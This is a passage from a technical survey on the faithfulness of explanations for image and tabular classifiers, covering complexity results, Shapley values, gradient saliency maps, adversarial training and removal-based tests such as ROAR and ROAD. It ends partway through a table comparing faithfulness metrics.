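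Darwiche and Marquis report that it is NP-complete to decide whether two free binary decision diagrams (FBDDs) both output 1 on some input. If one diagram is the classifier and the other detects realistic inputs, this amounts to asking whether any realistic input would change a prediction of 0 to 1. Such questions take only polynomial time for a single FBDD. FBDDs in general are therefore not self-aligned unless P = NP, although decision trees are.

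Linear classifiers fail for a similar reason (Theorem 5). Suppose that four features have weights 3, 5, 6 and 8. The classifier outputs 1 if the total weight of the features that are on is at most 9, and a linear detector accepts totals of at least 9. All four features are on, so the total is 22 and the output is 0. Without the detector, switching off the features with the largest weights first, 8 and then 6, quickly flips the output. But this leaves a total of 8, which the detector rejects. A realistic flip requires a total of exactly 9, which means switching off the features with weights 5 and 8.

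Finding numbers that add up to a given total is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. Since the smallest change for a linear classifier without a detector is easy to find, no fast method can merge the two linear models into one unless P = NP. But subset-sum is hard only when the numbers have many digits. With small whole numbers, a computer can list every reachable total, so a linear model with coarsely rounded weights would avoid this difficulty.

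### How far the theorems reach

All of these results concern the worst case. They rule out a method that is fast for every classifier and detector, but explanations may still be fast to compute for a particular pair. The classifier in the proof of Theorem 2, for example, recognises only one input, so it is unlike classifiers used in practice. The theorems also do not apply to approximate methods such as LIME, which offer no guarantee. Amir and colleagues assume binary features, though they say some of the results extend to other discrete inputs.

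The most serious limitation is the assumption that a detector is available. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that detecting unrealistic inputs is hard in theory and in practice, often harder than the original prediction task, and they allow $\pi$ to be an approximation. But the guarantee covers every input the detector accepts, so a single wrongly accepted input can break it. If the detector in the two-feature example wrongly accepted $(1,0)$, then $x_1 = 1$ would no longer be a sufficient reason. For a photograph, one wrongly accepted image among astronomically many could invalidate an explanation in the same way, and an exhaustive search for counterexamples is likely to find it.

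### Shapley values

A yes-or-no detector also treats common and barely possible inputs alike. Conditional Shapley values use probabilities instead, but the data distribution can make them hard to compute even for a trivial model. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proves this for a model that returns one of its features. Computing the values is NP-hard under one of the simplest distributions with dependent features, in which all the other features depend only on the one returned. It is #P-hard if the distribution consists of the rows of a dataset, although computing the model's average output takes only one pass over the rows.

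*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) compares how hard different kinds of Shapley values are to compute. For decision trees, linear regression and tree ensembles that predict a number, interventional values are quick to compute from the rows of a dataset, while conditional values are NP-hard to compute. The fast method also works for some distributions with dependent features, such as hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved state links each feature to the next.

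The gap disappears for more complex models. If the trees vote on a class, as in many random forests, both versions are NP-hard. For neural networks with sigmoid units, even Baseline Shapley values, which use a single reference input, have no fast exact method under standard assumptions. Computation time is therefore a reason to choose interventional values only when the model is simple, since an analyst has to approximate either version for a neural network.

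### Cheaper guarantees

The choice of replacement function also affects how hard explanations are to compute for neural networks. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) shows that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete if a fixed baseline replaces the other features, because checking a candidate takes only one run of the network. The problem is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete if the prediction must stay the same under every allowed change to those features. If the prediction must stay the same with a given probability, even checking a candidate involves a counting problem. A fixed baseline, such as a black picture, therefore requires the least computation, but it is also the kind of replacement that produced the crosswords and mazes.

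Accepting a small chance of error can make explanations much shorter. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) gives an example with 1,000 features, all equal to 1. The first has a weight of 1,000, the others have a weight of 1, and the model outputs 1 if the total reaches 1,250. A strict sufficient reason needs 251 features. But if we keep the first feature and set the others to 0 or 1 at random, the output stays the same with a probability above 0.999999, so the first feature alone is enough for almost any purpose.

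They also found a fast method that gets close to the smallest such explanation for any linear model. It ranks the features by how strongly they support the prediction and adds them in that order, using random samples to estimate the probability. The method sets each feature outside the explanation by an independent coin flip, so it ignores correlations between features and gives no guarantee for realistic inputs.

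Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, obtained a fast method that does respect the data, but for a model's overall behaviour instead of a single prediction. Their score is the probability that two rows of a dataset get the same prediction if they have the same values for the features in $S$. Within a group of matching rows, let $p_c$ be the share that the model assigns to class $c$. Two rows drawn at random from the group agree with probability

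$$\sum_c p_c^2,$$

and the score is the average over groups, weighted by their size. Adding a feature to $S$ splits the groups, which can only raise this average or leave it unchanged. If half the rows are $(1,1)$ and half are $(0,0)$, the two-feature model scores 0.5 when $S$ is empty and 1 when it contains $x_1$.

An analyst can therefore start with all the features and keep dropping one as long as the score stays above a chosen level. Once no single feature can be dropped, no smaller subset of the remaining features would keep the score above that level. This shortcut fails for individual predictions, because learning more can make a prediction less certain. For example, 90% of applicants with a high salary might get a loan, but only half of those who are also under 20. Bassan and colleagues show that the corresponding problem for a single prediction is NP-hard.

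The method works for any model, including a neural network, and it runs the model only on real rows, so it creates no unfamiliar inputs. But it cannot explain why the bank refused a particular loan. Its guarantee also covers only the dataset. If salaries are recorded to the cent, almost every row forms its own group, and salary gets a nearly perfect score even if the model never uses it.

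## Gradient maps and models that are stable away from the data

A gradient map explains a single prediction from the original photograph, without replacing any part of it with a grey patch or invented background. For each pixel, it shows how fast the class score changes when that pixel's value changes slightly. But the gradient covers small changes in every direction, and most of those directions lead away from realistic inputs.

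Suppose realistic inputs form a smooth surface, the data manifold. At each input, the tangent space contains the directions that stay close to this surface. If ten underlying numbers generate all the realistic images of 32 by 32 pixels, the tangent space has 10 dimensions out of 1,024. The other 1,014 dimensions lead off the manifold, where the training data do not determine what the output should be.

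The models $f = x_1$ and $g = 11x_1 - 10x_2$, which agree on all data in which the two features are equal, show the consequence. Their gradients split into a part along the data and a part at right angles to it:

$$\nabla f = (1, 0) = (0.5,\, 0.5) + (0.5,\, -0.5),$$
$$\nabla g = (11, -10) = (0.5,\, 0.5) + (10.5,\, -10.5).$$

The part of the gradient along the data is the same for both models and gives each feature equal weight, as conditional Shapley values do. The rest, which makes up nearly all of the gradient of $g$, describes only how the model behaves on inputs in which the features differ.

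### Adding the same function to every logit

Many saliency maps use the gradient of a logit, a class's output before softmax. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed that such a map can take almost any form without any change in the predictions. Let $z_i(x)$ be the logits, and add the same function $s(x)$ to all of them. Then

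$$\frac{e^{z_i + s}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + s}} = \frac{e^{s}\, e^{z_i}}{e^{s} \sum_j e^{z_j}} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \text{but} \qquad \nabla(z_i + s) = \nabla z_i + \nabla s.$$

The two networks give identical probabilities for every input, including unrealistic ones, so even unlimited queries could not show which map is right unless the analyst can see the logits. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this with an altered image classifier. Heat maps based on its logits highlighted the upper left corner whichever class the network assigned, but the alteration did not change heat maps based on its probabilities.

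The gradient of the log probability avoids the problem:

$$\nabla \log p_i = \nabla z_i - \sum_j p_j \nabla z_j.$$

Adding $s$ changes both terms by $\nabla s$, so the change cancels. However, a fine ripple can change this gradient greatly while hardly affecting the output. For example, adding $0.001 \sin(100{,}000\,x)$ to the log probability, where $x$ is one pixel's value, moves the log probability by at most 0.001 but can move its gradient by 100. Researchers have not settled on either choice. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that gradient methods gave considerably different results for logits and probabilities, and that they located the relevant region better with logits.

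If logit gradients can be arbitrary, it is puzzling that those of ordinary networks often outline the object. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits also hold information about what images in each class look like, even though predicting the labels does not require it. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They gave one network extra training that pulled its logit gradients towards the directions in which an image becomes more typical of its class. They gave a second network training with the opposite effect, and penalized large gradients in a third. The second network's training made its gradient maps noisier, while the other two methods made the maps cleaner.

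The maps from the two improved networks were also better than the ordinary network's own gradients at finding pixels that the *ordinary* network could lose without harm. A map can therefore pass a removal test because it reflects the data well, even if it comes from a different model. Srinivas and Fleuret advise either not using logit gradients to interpret classifiers or using them only with networks trained in one of these two ways.

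### Gradients and planted features

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether pixels with large gradients matter more than pixels with small ones. Their test, DiffROAR, has four steps.

1. Train a network and rank the pixels of every image by the size of their gradients.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top $k$% of pixels and another that keeps only the bottom $k$%, with zeros elsewhere.
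3. Train a new network of the same type on each copy.
4. Subtract the accuracy for the bottom pixels from the accuracy for the top ones.

A random ranking scores zero on average. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the score was negative whenever $k$ was below 40%, so the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful than those with the smallest. Ordinary fully connected networks scored above zero on photographs of house numbers, but mostly did no better than random on pictures of clothes.

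Networks with adversarial training did much better on all four datasets. Each step of this training searches for a small change to the image, within a fixed budget $\varepsilon$, that increases the network's error as much as possible, and then trains the network on the altered image. Larger budgets gave higher scores.

DiffROAR shows which pixels help a newly trained network, but the original network may have used different ones. Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew which pixels were informative. Each image has two blocks, stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same in every image. The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blacking out the pattern almost never changed a prediction. Yet the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted the pattern as well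 as the digit, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues call it feature leakage when the gradient marks places where the evidence appears in other images. When they always put the digit on top, the gradients of ordinary networks marked only the digit.

A simplified version shows the mechanism. Each input has ten numbers. One of the first five, chosen at random, is $+1$ or $-1$ and gives the class, and the other nine are zero. The model

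$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$$

is always right, but its gradient is 1 for all five numbers, although four of them are empty in any given input. A linear model cannot avoid this. A network with a hidden layer could, but Shah and colleagues proved that, for infinitely wide networks, one of the classifiers that separate the classes by the largest margin has the same flaw.

The gradient is accurate in that adding a mark in an empty place would change the output. But the input would then contain two marks, which never happens in the data. The highlighted pattern in BlockMNIST plausibly has the same cause, because a digit appearing there would give the image two digits.

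### How much of a gradient follows the data

Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured how closely gradients align with the data manifold. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images to a few numbers and reconstructs them, to generate handwritten digits from ten numbers each, so they knew the exact tangent space at every image. They divided the length of the gradient's projection onto the tangent space by the length of the gradient. A ratio of 1 means the gradient lies entirely in the tangent space, and a random direction gives about $\sqrt{10/1024} \approx 0.1$.

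Alignment averaged 0.31 for ordinary networks and 0.68 for adversarially trained ones. Multiplying the ordinary networks' gradients by the input raised their average to 0.40. Adversarial training also improved alignment on the other datasets in the comparison.

People preferred maps that were closer to the data. When participants compared two maps for the same digit, they chose the one with the larger share in the tangent space as more structured 315 times and the other 143 times, although the average shares were close (0.38 and 0.32). On photographs, they chose the better-aligned map as the one that highlighted the object better 217 times and the other 36 times.

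High accuracy does not produce this alignment. During ordinary training, gradients quickly became more aligned, then less aligned as the network fitted the labels more closely. Bordt and colleagues constructed a classification problem in which a network makes no errors, but almost half of its gradients lie along the data and almost half lie at right angles to it.

They consider alignment necessary for a good explanation but not sufficient. A random direction from the tangent space also looks structured, although it has nothing to do with the model. Someone who accepts any response of the model as evidence would dispute even that alignment is necessary. The off-manifold part of the gradient of $g$ looks meaningless to a reader who knows only the data, but it correctly shows that a small sensor fault could double the output.

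### Off-manifold robustness

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, traced aligned gradients to a property of the model, off-manifold robustness. A model has this property if small random changes that leave the manifold affect its output little compared with small random changes in general. For a random change $u$ with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, let $u_{\text{off}}$ be the part at right angles to the tangent space, and $\nabla_{\text{off}} f$ the same part of the gradient. When $\sigma$ is small, the output changes by approximately the gradient times the change in input, so

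$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(x + u_{\text{off}}) - f(x))^2\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(x + u) - f(x))^2\bigr]} \approx \frac{\sigma^2 \|\nabla_{\text{off}} f\|^2}{\sigma^2 \|\nabla f\|^2} = \frac{\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}.$$

The left side measures how much of the model's sensitivity points off the manifold, and the right side measures how much of its gradient does. Off-manifold robustness and aligned gradients are therefore equivalent for small changes. By this measure, about 90% of a gradient with a tangent share of 0.31 points off the manifold, and about 54% still does when the share is 0.68.

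Training for robustness discourages sensitivity both along the data and off the manifold. A penalty on the squared gradient, for example, applies equally to all directions. But a classifier must respond to realistic differences between classes, which keeps the part of its gradient along the data from vanishing, while the off-manifold part can shrink without changing the model's output on the data. Among linear models that agree with $f$ and $g$ on the data, this penalty selects $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$, whose gradient has no off-manifold part. If a faulty sensor reports $x_2$ as 0.9 instead of 1, the output falls only from 1 to 0.95.

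Too much robustness is harmful. In experiments on CIFAR-10 with three training methods at many strengths, increasing the strength at first made networks less sensitive to off-manifold changes, while their sensitivity along the data stayed roughly constant. Beyond some point, sensitivity along the data fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply. The gradients looked most natural at an intermediate strength. A tumour classifier trained past that point would start to lose sensitivity to realistic differences between scans that should affect the diagnosis.

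Srinivas and colleagues scored how natural a gradient map looked by comparing it with an image generator's estimate of how to make the picture more typical of the data. A high score therefore shows that the map resembles the data, but is weaker evidence that it describes the classifier correctly. They also acknowledge that they have not rigorously proved that robust training produces off-manifold robustness in deep networks.

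*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) suggests that the alignment is limited. It compares the main directions of variation among natural images with those among the inputs that a model assigns to a class. Even for the most robust models, the overlap was only slightly above chance. This suggests that robust models still accept many inputs that look nothing like real images. It does not contradict the earlier findings, because those concern small changes around real images.

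### Why the maps are sparse

Adversarially trained networks often produce sparse maps, in which a few pixels stand out and most are near zero. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, trace this to how the training measures the size of an attack. The usual rule lets the attacker change every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$. Close to the input, the largest possible effect on the output is then

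$$\max_{|u_i| \le \varepsilon} \nabla f \cdot u = \varepsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|,$$

so training favours gradients whose absolute values have a small sum. The gradients $(3, 4)$ and $(5, 0)$ have the same length, but their sums are 7 and 5, so the sparse one is better. If the rule limits the length of the whole change instead, the two are equally good.

Lunk and colleagues proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer and two classes. Training approaches a best possible classifier that minimises the average of this sum plus a measure of complexity, as the data and the network grow and the attacks shrink at suitable rates. The proof covers a close variant of adversarial training, not the usual procedure or deep networks. In their experiments, deep networks also developed sparser gradients under the usual rule, but not when the rule limited the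 length of the change.

A sparse map therefore partly reflects the developer's choice of attack, and the features it leaves out may also carry evidence. In the bank example, where salary and taxable income are always equal, using only the salary and using half of each give the same sum, so this penalty alone does not determine which the model does.

### Stable, convincing and faithful maps

Adversarial training makes maps more convincing, but the evidence that it makes them more faithful is mixed. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) compares ordinary networks, adversarially trained networks, and adversarially trained networks with an added layer that blurs internal features. The table shows the results for plain gradient maps. The faithfulness score comes from a removal test, and the instability score compares changes in the map with changes in the logits.

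| Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity, clothes (higher is sparser) | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Sparsity, CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Instability, clothes (lower is better) | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Instability, CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Faithfulness, clothes (higher is better) | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Faithfulness, CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
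| Trust in the classification, from 1 to 5 | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

The 65 graduate students who rated the maps trusted the adversarially trained networks much more, although faithfulness hardly changed and these networks were about ten percentage points less accurate. Faithfulness improved more for integrated gradients on CIFAR-10, from 0.42 to 0.49. Adversarial training kept the maps steadier when Bhusal and colleagues added noise to the image, but the instability score got worse. The score may have worsened partly because it divides by the change in the network's logits, which is smaller for a robust network.

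Stability can also conflict with faithfulness when the network stays the same. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness* that a fair test of an explanation method should compare inputs that the *model* treats as similar, not just inputs that look alike. They generated such inputs by requiring the predicted class's logit to stay close to its original value. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, was the second most stable method but had the lowest faithfulness score. Integrated gradients was less stable but more faithful. A method that returned the same map for every image would be perfectly stable but explain nothing. Relying on logits also weakens the test, because adding the same function of the input to every logit can change which inputs count as similar without changing any prediction.

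*Smaller is Better* (2025) found that adversarial training improved gradient maps on traffic signs, but that pruning, which deletes some of a network's connections, produced the most faithful ones. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns that outside images, robust features may not match patterns that people recognise, and that adversarial training can make explanations less faithful.

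Gradient maps can also be manipulated deliberately. In networks built from ReLU units, the output is made of flat pieces joined at edges, and the gradient is constant on each piece. Sarpong and Commey explain that a tiny change to the image can cross an edge and alter the map abruptly while the prediction barely changes. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proposes projecting the map onto the tangent space, which removes the part that is easiest to manipulate, though estimating that space takes a lot of computation for large photographs. The projected map is $(0.5, 0.5)$ for both $f$ and $g$, so it hides the weakness of $g$, as conditional Shapley values do.

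## Testing an explanation when the test itself changes the input

Like most researchers, Bhusal and colleagues measured the faithfulness of their gradient maps with a removal test, which removes features from the input and checks how far the model's prediction falls. If the model was not trained on inputs like the altered ones, its prediction may fall whichever features are removed. The test then has the same fault it is meant to detect, as happened with the top-$k$ test on an ordinary ResNet-50.

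### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to avoid testing networks on altered images unlike those they were trained on. Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), trains new networks on the altered images.

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the explanation method.
2. Replace the top 10% with the average colour.
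3. Train a new network from random weights on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Do this five times and take the average.
4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

The better the ranking, the faster accuracy should fall, because the new networks cannot find the missing evidence elsewhere.

Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs cut the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on unmodified images from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to classify them was still there.

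Three popular methods did worse than random removal on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs: plain gradients, integrated gradients, and guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network. They also did no better than a Sobel filter, which marks the edges in a picture without using the network. SmoothGrad did not beat random removal either, but two variants of it easily did. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients from the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

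### What a new network reveals about the old one

ROAR tests a newly trained model instead of the network that the explanation is about. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR's score as more an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of the dataset. Suppose the bank's model uses only the salary, and an explanation correctly marks the salary. After ROAR removes the salary, a new model learns to use taxable income instead and predicts just as well, so the correct explanation gets the worst possible score.

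Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the networks differ, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels very probably informed the original network too. They also expect accuracy to fall suddenly once the last of a set of redundant features is removed. That helps only if the ranking eventually reaches all of them, and there is no reason for an explanation of a model that ignores taxable income to rank it highly.

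Their own demonstration shows how far the two questions can diverge. They generated data with 16 features,

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}, \qquad y = 1 \text{ if } z > 0,$$

where $a$ is zero except in the first four places, so only four features carry any trace of $z$. The noise $\eta$ reaches all 16. They then removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve uninformative ones. The accuracy of the original linear model soon fell, while models retrained at each step lost nothing until the informative features began to go. Hooker and colleagues took this as evidence that a test without retraining rewards a worthless ranking.

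But the original model uses the twelve features. The noise is about ten times as strong as the signal, and a least-squares model cancels it by subtracting features from one another. Removing some of the twelve disrupts this cancellation, but a new model can learn to cancel the noise with the four that remain. The early fall therefore reflects a real dependence in the original model, and ROAR shows which features contain information about the label.

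### The mask as a clue

Retraining also creates a new problem because the new network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted early on. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trained a network on the masks alone to measure how much it could learn from them. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it reached almost 80% accuracy with the masks from one method, compared with 85% for a network given the full photographs.

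They separated the pixels' contribution from the mask's. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the altered picture, and let $I$ stand for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Then

$$I(x'; C) = I(x'; C \mid M) + I(M; C) - I(M; C \mid x').$$

The left side limits how accurate a new network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, and the test should measure only this term. The second term is the information in the mask. The third is the information the mask would still add for someone who had already seen the altered picture.

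Rong and colleagues illustrate this with the task of telling whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. Suppose both positions are equally common and an accurate explanation marks the whole object. Once the object is removed, the remaining pixels contain no information about the class, so the first term is 0. The position of the hole reveals the class, so the second term is 1 bit. If the hole is filled with grey, it is visible in the altered picture, so the third term is 0. The total is then 1 bit, the new network is always right, and ROAR gives an accurate explanation the lowest score. If the filling hid the hole perfectly, the third term would be 1 bit, the total would be 0, and accuracy would drop to 50%.

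One remedy is to fill in the removed pixels so that the gap is hard to detect. The method sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the method solves their equations together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network cannot recognise the filled area by its regularity.

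The researchers ranked eight explanation methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. When they filled the removed pixels with a fixed colour, the two rankings were uncorrelated (−0.01). With the new filling, the correlation rose to 0.61. Retraining also became almost unnecessary, because rankings with and without it had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 in the two removal orders. The final method, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), therefore tests the original network. It took 33 seconds to evaluate one explanation method, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR.

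ROAD also changes how explanation methods rank. Among four versions of integrated gradients on CIFAR-10, the SmoothGrad version ranked last when the most important pixels were removed first, replaced with a fixed colour, and the model was retrained. With ROAD's filling, it ranked first whether the most or the least important pixels were removed first, ahead of the squared and variance versions that did well in the original ROAR experiments. Those experiments used different datasets, but the reversal is a reason to distrust their ranking.

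Tests that use different removal orders can agree and still be wrong. According to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), both ROAR and ROAD have a persistent bias related to how blurry a map is. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), smoothing one method's maps was enough to make its ROAR score match the best. A likely reason is that a network can infer an isolated missing pixel from its neighbours, but not the middle of a large hole.

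### Evaluators trained on random fragments

EVAL-X, the test for coded highlights from *Have We Learned to Explain?*, trains a separate evaluator on inputs that keep each feature with a probability of one half. Its main target was L2X, which trains a selector and a predictor together. On handwritten digits, L2X reached 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel per image by using the pixel's position as a code. Given the same pixels, EVAL-X was right 11.4% of the time, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

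The one-pixel explanation was also out of distribution for the evaluator. The random fragments used to train it contained about 392 of an image's 784 pixels, so a fragment with one pixel would almost never occur. The verdict is surely right in this case, since one pixel cannot identify a digit. But for less extreme explanations, a low score could result from the evaluator having been trained on too few small fragments. Choosing the share of kept features at random during training, as some training schemes for language models do, would reduce this risk.

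*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) controls the size of the fragments directly. It fine-tunes the original model on inputs with up to a share $\beta$ of the features removed at random, much as in Counterfactual Training. The test then removes a random part of the marked features, up to the same limit. For example, if an image has 1,000 pixels, $\beta$ is 0.1 and the explanation marks 300 pixels, removing half of the marked pixels would take out 150, so the limit reduces this to 100. The same fine-tuned model is used for every explanation method, so no method's masks can leak into it.

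To check the test itself, Zheng and colleagues took explanations from an established method and replaced more and more of each with noise. They assumed that noisier explanations are worse, so a good test's score should fall as the noise rises. The table shows the correlation between the noise level and the score when the most important pixels were removed, where −1 is perfect and 1 is exactly backwards. Grad-CAM, one of the two methods, builds a coarse heat map from a late layer of the network.

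| Explanation and dataset | Ordinary removal | ROAR | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | 0.99 | −0.60 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, Tiny ImageNet | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ordinary removal and ROAR both ranked the noisier maps higher. This fits the bias towards maps with certain textures, since noise breaks up Grad-CAM's smooth regions, although in this case the bias favoured scattered pixels. When the least important pixels were removed first, all the tests ranked the maps correctly on these images.

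The check is easier than the real task, because a test that can tell a map from a noisier version of itself may still not compare two different methods fairly. The correct order is also known only if the starting map was good. F-Fidelity still evaluates a fine-tuned copy of the model, and Hase and colleagues found that training on incomplete inputs changes how explanation methods rank, so a ranking for the copy may not hold for the original.

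### Randomised weights

Another kind of test changes the model instead of the input. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, or trained it on randomised labels, and checked how much the explanations changed. An explanation that stays the same cannot depend on what the network learned. According to *Have We Learned to Explain?*, even random weights and labels produced explanations that seemed acceptable in these tests.

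The Sobel filter is the extreme case. It outlines the objects in a photograph, which may well convince a reader, but the outline is the same for every network. Randomising a network's weights therefore leaves the outline unchanged, which shows that it doesn't explain the network, and this test creates no unfamiliar inputs.

The test can only reject explanations. A method that used the network's weights to scatter scores over the image would pass the test, because its map would change with each network, but it wouldn't explain any of them. Even a faithful method should give somewhat similar maps for trained and untrained networks, because an untrained convolutional network may also respond to edges.

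### Planted answers

Researchers can also build a dataset in which they know which features matter, as Shah and colleagues did with BlockMNIST. *Have We Learned to Explain?* uses artificial data with eleven features, where the sign of the eleventh decides which of the others determine the label. A good explanation should therefore always include the eleventh feature. On one version of the data, L2X selected it only 24.3% of the time, because the choice of other features was enough to show its predictor which ones determined the label. REAL-X, which trains its predictor on random subsets of the features, selected it every time.

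Building a predictive feature into the data does not ensure that the model uses it. *DECAF* (You, 2026) therefore measures the model's behaviour separately. It trains classifiers to recognise an object's shape in scenes where wall colour is correlated with shape, then reverses the correlation at test time. A model loses accuracy after the reversal if it relies on wall colour, but not if it relies on shape. This test measures reliance without removing pixels, and its result can be used to check an explanation.

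You's method compares two versions of a picture that differ in one factor, such as the wall, while gradually revealing both. It counts a difference in the model's output as evidence if it agrees with the difference in output between the complete pictures, and as fragility if the outputs for the complete pictures hardly differ. Over 52 stages of training, the amount by which evidence for the wall exceeded evidence for the shape correlated at 0.936 with the loss of accuracy under reversal. In a separate test on natural photographs, changing only how the pictures were revealed raised the total response by almost 80%. A single removal score would have combined the evidence, which hardly changed, with the fragility, which more than quadrupled.

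Reversing a correlation requires control over the data, which is easy with computer-generated scenes but rarely possible with hospital scans. An explanation method that passes this test on coloured shapes may still fail on a larger network that relies on many weak cues.

### The same output by a different route

Even when a few marked pixels restore the prediction, the network may have reached it differently than it did on the full image. Zhang and McMillan (2025) call this pathway rerouting in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*. They studied the insertion score, which starts from a blank image, adds pixels in order of importance and averages the network's confidence in the original class as the pixels are added.

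EQO is an optimiser that searches directly for the map with the highest insertion score. It scored higher than every established method in the comparison, but its maps were scattered fragments. A further experiment then tested whether the network still depended on its original computation.

1. Run the network on the complete photograph and look at its channels, the feature detectors, in a late layer.
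2. Switch off the channel whose loss lowers the confidence most, and continue until the confidence has halved.
3. Keep these channels off and compute the insertion score again.
4. Divide the new score by the old one to get $\rho$, the share that survives.

| Method, on ResNet-50 | Insertion score | Share that survives ($\rho$) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.433 |
| RISE, which averages random masks | 0.480 | 0.382 |
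| EQO | 0.849 | 0.822 |
| EQO with the ClipGrad constraint | 0.590 | 0.422 |

Switching off the channels that had supported the original prediction left EQO's fragments with 82% of their score. Switching off the same number of random channels barely changed any method's score, so the lower values for Grad-CAM and RISE reflect the loss of the supporting channels. EQO could also start from a completely black picture and make ResNet-50 predict the requested class for 97.1% of targets, so it had evidently learned to draw patterns with the mask itself.

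ClipGrad blocks any step of the search that would push the network's internal values further from those for the complete photograph. It cut the success rate on black pictures to 0.1%, but it also removed most of EQO's advantage in the insertion score.

The finding is mainly a warning about methods that optimise the score researchers use to judge them, as Parallel Local Search does with Sufficiency. The established methods showed no comparable rerouting. The measurement also shares a weakness with other removal tests, because switching off channels can put the network into internal states that never occur in normal use. On a vision transformer, where Zhang and McMillan masked patches instead of channels, $\rho$ was 0.453 for EQO and slightly higher for two established methods. They suggest that ROAD's filling or more realistic altered images might limit rerouting, but did not test this.

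### Three metrics, three winners

Even if a model handled missing features perfectly, tests could still disagree, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Their example has four features and a model that scores 20 when all are present. Dividing by 20 turns the scores into probabilities.

| Features present | Score |
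|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 20 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 8 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 17 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 18 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 19 |
| 2, 3 | 7 |
| 3, 4 | 6 |
| 1, 4 | 5 |
| 1, 2 | 1 |

Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Explanation A gives the features exactly these values, B gives them 2, 4, 3 and 1, and C gives them 2, 1, 4 and 3. Sufficiency and Comprehensiveness look only at the two highest-ranked features. The third metric, infidelity, is here the average squared gap between a feature's value and the drop when that feature alone is missing. For B it is

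$$\tfrac14\left[(2-12)^2 + (4-3)^2 + (3-2)^2 + (1-1)^2\right] = 25.5.$$

| Explanation | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
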